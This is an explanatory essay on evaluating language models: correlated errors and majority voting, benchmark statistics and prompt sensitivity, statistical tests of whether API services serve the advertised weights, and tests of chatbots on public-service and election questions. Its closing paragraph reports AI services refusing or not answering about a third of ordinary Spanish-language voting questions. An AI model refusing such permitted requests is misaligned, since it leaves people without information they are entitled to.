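Models that judge the same material can also agree without being right. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from math tutoring. Their agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60. The two human raters had agreed at only about 0.59 before they discussed the cases, so the right answers were partly a matter of judgment. Even so, judging the models' labels only by how well the models agreed would have made the labels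 seem more reliable than they were.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

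The researchers conclude that the models have collectively learned nearly every answer, but that voting can't recover those answers because the models' errors are correlated. The 98.4 percent is weak evidence that the models have learned the answers, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7 percent of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Chen tested the effect of answer format directly, using 79 graduate-level science questions. At least one model got each question right when the models could choose an answer from a list, but all of them failed on 10 of the same questions (12.7 percent) when they had to write their own answers.

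The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost 10 points above their average of 74.6 percent. Voting would therefore have helped someone who didn't know which model was best, but someone who did know would have done better using that model alone, because weaker models sometimes outvoted it.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Several models can fail the same question for reasons unrelated to what they have learned in common, as happened with the hardest Colombian questions. Some questions referred to a document that the models never received. One depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training text. In others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid. One question had an option that mistakenly read "thirty percent (10%)".

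Question format can also create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the clearest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with those letters when the options changed order, but it came mostly from one very small model.

Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities nobody can look up, allow a closer look at the causes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 2.5 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

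e = μ + c_j + u

Here μ is the model's average bias, c_j is the additional error it repeats every time it answers question j, and u is the error that varies from one sample to the next. Averaging many samples removes most of u but doesn't change μ or c_j. Because c_j accounted for about 91 percent of the variation, averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7 percent.

Different models also shared much of c_j. The average errors of two models on the same questions correlated at 0.83, or at about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. They named three possible causes: similar training text, properties of the questions, and faulty answer keys. To test the last one, they looked for questions on which the models agreed but differed from the answer key by a factor of more than 30, and found 29. The models were right on all four whose answers could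 be checked, and most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the models' shared error by 5.3 percent, so faulty keys explain little of it.

All the models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about 17 percent of c_j. The study can't separate the other two causes, because a question may be misleading precisely when most pages on the subject contain the same mistake. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gives a possible example, in which four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. If their errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong almost half the time to produce so many shared errors. Shared text could explain this, but so could questions that are hard for any model.

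Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, also give evidence that mistakes in answer keys don't fully explain the errors that models share. They tested whether pairs of models accept the same false claims. On a set of simple, carefully checked statements with almost no labeling errors, the models' errors still correlated at 0.28.

### Do models from different families share fewer mistakes?

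Asking models from different developers helps less than one might expect. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors.

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.833 | 0.825 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Kim and colleagues compared about 60,000 pairs of models on HuggingFace, enough to detect a small effect, while the Fermi study had only 105 pairs. Seven of its 15 models are Qwens, so its comparison largely tests whether Qwens resemble one another. Its correlations are also so high for all pairs that a family effect could add little. Kim and colleagues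 also counted identical wrong options, whereas the Fermi study measured how far estimates missed and in which direction. Two models could favor different wrong options and still both underestimate the same large quantity.

Even a real reduction in correlation may bring little benefit. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, Gorbett and colleagues show that the share both accept is

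p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Choosing a more accurate second model matters at least as much as choosing one from another family. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. The 0.36 and 0.26 in the table come from classifiers that the team trained on the models' activations. With those classifiers, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. With a second kind of classifier, the share was slightly higher in mixed pairs (8.9 percent) than in same-family pairs (8.4 percent).

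### When combining models helps

Voting can't produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them got the same 17 wrong (5.2 percent). Chen's estimate of this share from the correlations between pairs of models was 2.1 percent. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain.

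Below that ceiling, a vote works best when the models are about equally good. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points lower than the group's best member on harder questions and 2 points lower on easier ones. But when Chen chose models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three of them beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. Similarly, in the Fermi results, teams of five comparable models had 6.6 percent less error than teams of copies of each, but no mixture significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

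A panel can also be more accurate than its best member when the task depends less on knowledge that the models may all lack. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models judged other models' answers to questions about images. People checked 400 of the verdicts by deciding whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. The panel was right on 96.0 percent and the best single judge on 92.5 percent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise identifies independent errors as the most important condition for choosing an answer by consensus.

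Letting the models debate first doesn't make their agreement stronger evidence that they are right. In the Fermi study, three rounds of debate among copies of one model reduced the spread of their estimates by 93 percent but left their shared error almost unchanged. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on its own consensus answers made its answers more consistent but reduced its knowledge.

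### What disagreement signals

If two models give different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, both could still be wrong. Disagreement is therefore a reason to check an answer, although how likely the majority is to be wrong when models disagree depends on the task. In Kohli's panel, the majority was right 90.9 percent of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1 percent when any of them differed. For the eleven judges of answers about images, the figures were 99.1 and 94.8 percent.

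A second model can help check an answer without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a way to do this without an answer key. The second model reads the first model's answer and computes how improbable its tokens are. If they are very improbable, the answer may be wrong even if the first model gave it a high probability, so the system can withhold it or send it to a person.

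But many mistakes cause no disagreement. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of activation classifiers, disagreement with a second model exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate model's errors. We can find some of the rest by also asking the opposite question. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and both accept "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", we can tell without an answer key that they share a mistake. If both accept only the first statement, which is false, their answers are consistent and they agree, so this check misses the mistake.

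## How should a test of models allow for this variation?

A benchmark usually gives each model one score, the percentage of questions it gets right, which doesn't show whether two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models both score 80 percent on 1,000 questions, so each gets 200 wrong. They could miss the same 200 questions, or they could have no mistakes in common, in which case exactly one model is right on 400 questions and both are right on the other 600.

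The number of questions on which the models differ also determines how much a gap between their scores means. For each question, write 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the difference between the scores. The standard error is the typical amount by which this difference would change if the test had used another random set of questions of the same kind. For two models of about equal accuracy, it is

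SE = √k / n

where n is the number of questions and k is the number on which the models differ. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.6 points if they differ on 40 and 2.0 points if they differ on 400.

Suppose the first model scores 81 percent and the second 79. If they differ on 40 questions, the first was right on 30 of these and the second on 10. Forty coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 450 tries, so the lead is probably real. If they differ on 400 questions, the split is 210 to 190, and 400 coin tosses would produce one at least that uneven about a third of the time.

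A tester who has only the two totals can't tell these cases apart. Testers then usually treat the models' mistakes as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points in both cases. A paired comparison, which compares the models question by question, usually gives a smaller standard error because models tend to fail on the same questions. It requires a record of every answer but no extra requests to the models.

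### Choices that can change the ranking

The standard error above covers only the choice of questions, but the wording and layout of the prompt can matter more. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples, such as spacing, capital letters and separators, and the accuracy of Llama 2 13B changed by up to 76 points. The best formats for one model were only weakly related to the best for another, so any single format gives some models an arbitrary advantage. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrases of each instruction, and found that a new paraphrase could change which model came first.

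Adding questions doesn't reduce this kind of error. Suppose switching prompts typically moves the gap between two models by 3 points in either direction. Going from 1,000 questions to 10,000 would cut the largest standard error above from 2.0 points to 0.6, but the 3-point variation between prompts would remain. Averaging over nine unrelated prompts would cut that variation to 1 point.

The number of answers per question matters because most models sample. A model that always gets 700 of the 1,000 questions right, and gets each of the other 300 right one time in three, has an expected score of 80 percent. If we run the whole test on it twice, the two runs will differ on about 133 questions, and the gap between their scores will have a standard error of 1.2 points. Averaging four answers per question would halve that standard error. Setting the temperature to zero, where a service allows it,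 doesn't remove all of the variation.

A scoring program has to extract the answer from the reply. If a model is right 85 percent of the time but the program fails to extract 6 percent of its correct answers, it scores about 80 percent. A model that is right 82 percent of the time and always uses the expected format would score higher. Using a language model as the judge instead solves much of this problem, but judges can favor models that make the same mistakes as they do.

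The mix of questions can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model scores 90 in coding and 60 in general knowledge, and another scores 80 and 72. With equal weights, the second model leads by 76 to 75. If coding counts for 60 percent, the first leads by 78 to 76.8. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* documents a widely used index that combines scores in this way. The current version covers nine benchmarks in knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The page lists 14 others as "legacy", including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which were standard tests until recently. A model's rank can therefore change when the list changes, even if the model stays the same. The company publishes its prompt templates and its rules for extracting answers, so other people can at least check those choices.

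### Are current models less sensitive?

The largest effects of formatting have probably shrunk. Sclar and colleagues found their 76-point difference in a 2023 model with 13 billion weights, while Malmqvist's adjectives changed the accuracy of GPT-4o mini by less than a point. *Flaw or Artifact?* also showed that rigid scoring had exaggerated some of the earlier results. But these studies changed different things in different prompts, so their numbers don't form a trend. Larger changes to a prompt still matter. The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on questions about British public services, drawn from a set of more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs based on the government's website. Adding worked examples to a prompt is a standard way to improve answers, but in this test it made them shorter and less accurate.

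*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. On a single try, the top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Their scores fell to between 80.5 and 92.4 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related versions. Given several chances, they succeeded at least once in every family, so they weren't simply unable to do these tasks.

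Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Models are therefore still sensitive, though the degree varies widely between them. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

A score from single tries can't show whether a model fails the same questions every time or fails at random. Suppose one model always fails the same 3 percent of questions, and another has a 3 percent chance of failing any question on each try. Both would score 97 percent on one try. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row, the first would still score 97 percent, but the second would score about 88.5 percent. A company could work around the first model's failures once it had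 found them, but the second model could fail on any question.

The exam is a limited measure of ordinary reliability. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The exam also has only 136 families of four prompts each. A score near 90 percent therefore has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and differences between neighboring models on the leaderboard may be due to chance. The versions within a family include related tasks as well as rewordings, so the exam doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

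### What a careful test costs

Each of these errors has its own remedy, and some of the remedies are nearly free.

| Step | Cost | Error it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Give all models the same questions and compare them question by question | Storing every answer | Luck in how hard the chosen questions are |
| Use m prompts for each task | m times as many requests, plus the work of writing the prompts | Dependence on one wording (divided by √m if the prompts' effects are unrelated) |
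| Collect K answers to each prompt | K times as many requests | Chance in sampling (divided by √K) |
| Have people read some of the answers marked wrong | A few hours of work | Correct answers that the scoring program missed |
| Report each skill separately | Wider error bars | Dependence on the mix of questions |
| Record the model version, settings, system prompt, tools, means of access and date | Almost nothing | Mistaking a changed setup for a difference between models |

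With 1,000 questions, five prompts and four answers to each, a test needs 20,000 requests per model. Asking each question five times, with a different prompt each time, takes only 5,000 and still reduces the error from both wording and sampling. But it can't separate the two, because every repeated answer also has a new prompt. Running the full design on 50 of the questions would give a rough idea of how much each contributes, and would take about 1,000 more requests.

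A test should report a score for each skill, even though this widens the error bars. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 percent of the wrong answers were on visual perception, and extra reasoning before the answer helped much less there than on text. Someone who wants a model to process written forms would learn little from the overall score. But dividing 1,000 questions among five skills leaves 200 for each, which makes the standard error for each skill about 2.2 times as large as for the whole test. With 20 skills, a tester should also expect about one difference to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

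### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each?

Giving every model the same prompt may seem unfair if the best prompt differs between models. An alternative is to search for each model's best prompt and compare the models using those. The right comparison depends on who will write the prompts later.

Suppose one model scores 82, 81, 80, 79 and 78 percent with five prompts, and another scores 90, 88, 84, 70 and 58. The first has the higher average (80 against 78), but the second has the higher maximum (90 against 82). A company that will use one fixed prompt should choose the second model and the prompt that scored 90. For a public chatbot, whose users will phrase the question in many different ways, the first is the safer choice. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly recommended the maximum over prompts for people building a particular application and the average for people developing general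 models.

Choosing the prompt on which a model scores best can inflate its score by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent whatever the prompt, and a tester tries ten prompts on a different set of 200 questions each. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the best of the ten will average about 84 percent. This inflation grows with the number of prompts, so it is largest for the model whose developer tried the most. To avoid it, testers can choose the prompts on one set of questions and score the models on another. They should also give every model the same number of attempts, because if one model gets an extensive prompt search and another gets a default prompt, the difference in their scores reflects the search as much as the models.

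For a public ranking, a shared set of varied prompts seems the better default, with the full range of scores reported alongside the average. This approach is cheaper, harder to manipulate, and closer to how people use an assistant. But it misses what a model could do when an expert uses it, so if the test is meant to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, the maximum score is the relevant figure.

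### Is the service still running the same model?

All of this assumes that the model behind a name stays the same. Many companies sell access to open models such as Llama, and a company can save money by rounding the weights more coarsely or substituting a smaller model. Because outputs vary anyway, a customer can't detect either change from a few odd answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester runs the published weights to collect reference completions, sends the same prompts to the service, and asks whether one distribution could have produced both sets. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

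MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two reference completions, y and y′ are two from the service, and E stands for the average. The function k measures how alike two completions are. In most of the paper's trials, the version of k that needed the fewest samples was the one that counts the positions at which both completions have the same token or character. The result is zero if the service's completions match the reference completions as well as the completions within each set match each other.

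Suppose the invented model A is the reference, model B is the service, and each completion is a single word. Two draws from A match 44.5 percent of the time, two from B 60.5 percent, and one from each 31.5 percent. The discrepancy is 0.445 + 0.605 − 2 × 0.315 = 0.42. To judge whether an observed discrepancy is too large to be due to chance, the tester repeatedly draws two samples from the reference model and computes the discrepancy between them. If fewer than 5 percent of these values are at least as large as the observed one, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

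This position-by-position measure can miss differences. Suppose the reference model produces "steep bank" half the time and "muddy river" the other half, while the service produces "steep river" and "muddy bank" equally often. Both produce each word equally often in each position, so the discrepancy is zero, although they never produce the same phrase.

In trials with 25 prompts and ten completions of each, the test detected 4-bit rounding of the weights at least 89 percent of the time in all five main models. It was much less dependable for 8-bit rounding, which it always detected in two 70-billion-weight Llamas but only 8 percent of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, barely above its false-alarm rate of 4 to 7 percent. It easily detected swapped models and changed temperatures. In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial services and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released.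 Checking one service cost less than five dollars, even with 50 completions per prompt.

A positive result shows that the outputs differ, but not why. Llama 3.1's standard template, for example, inserts the current date into the prompt, and the services appeared to leave it out. The researchers had to use an older template for their reference completions, because otherwise the test could have flagged a service that ran exactly the right weights.

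A later method, which *DiFR* (2025) summarizes, takes one completion per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the service's completion among the local ones. If the models are the same, high, middle and low ranks should be equally common. The method requires the reference model's probabilities, while the original test needs only text.

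Neither method works directly for a model whose weights are secret, because the tester has no reference copy. But the tester can use the original test to compare this month's completions with last month's from the same service. This would show that something had changed, but not whether the developer had altered the model, its instructions or its settings.

### Two tests of public chatbots

The developer of a public chatbot can change its model, system prompt or web search overnight. To allow for this, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria was consistency, meaning that a chatbot should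 give materially the same answer over time and however people word the question.

Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions. The most important weaknesses were that the chatbots gave outdated information and presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Clear failures of consistency were rarer, though Full Fact found a handful, including a case in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

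Daily repetition makes an occasional failure much easier to find. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on one day in five, a test on a single day has an 80 percent chance of missing the problem, while a week of daily tests has a 21 percent chance. But repetition alone doesn't identify the cause. An answer that changes between Sunday and Monday may reflect sampling, a new model or a different web page. Asking the question ten times each day would help. If the answers vary as much within Sunday as between the two days, sampling is enough to explain the change. Some answers should also change over time. If the government revises a figure, a chatbot that keeps giving the old one is wrong, even though its answers are consistent.

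The other test concerned voting in the 2026 American midterm elections. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports results for seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, a sensible way to get wordings people really use. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

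These are error rates for services under particular conditions, and for Claude the conditions could matter a great deal. Anthropic explains that Claude's training text stops at a certain date, but that Claude can look up later developments when web search is on. For the midterms, the company tested whether questions triggered a search, using more than 200 prompts in three variations each. Searching is a necessary step, but a model can search and still give the wrong deadline. The developer interface lacks the apps' system prompt, so a test of what voters see should use the apps, or at least report results for each means of access separately. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, another test of voting information, recorded whether the testers used a free account, a private browsing session or an account with a browsing history.

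Gardner's comparison of English and Spanish is easier to interpret because it uses the same questions in both. The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent in English. Harder questions can't explain that gap, but a shortage of Spanish sources might, since only 15 percent of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish.
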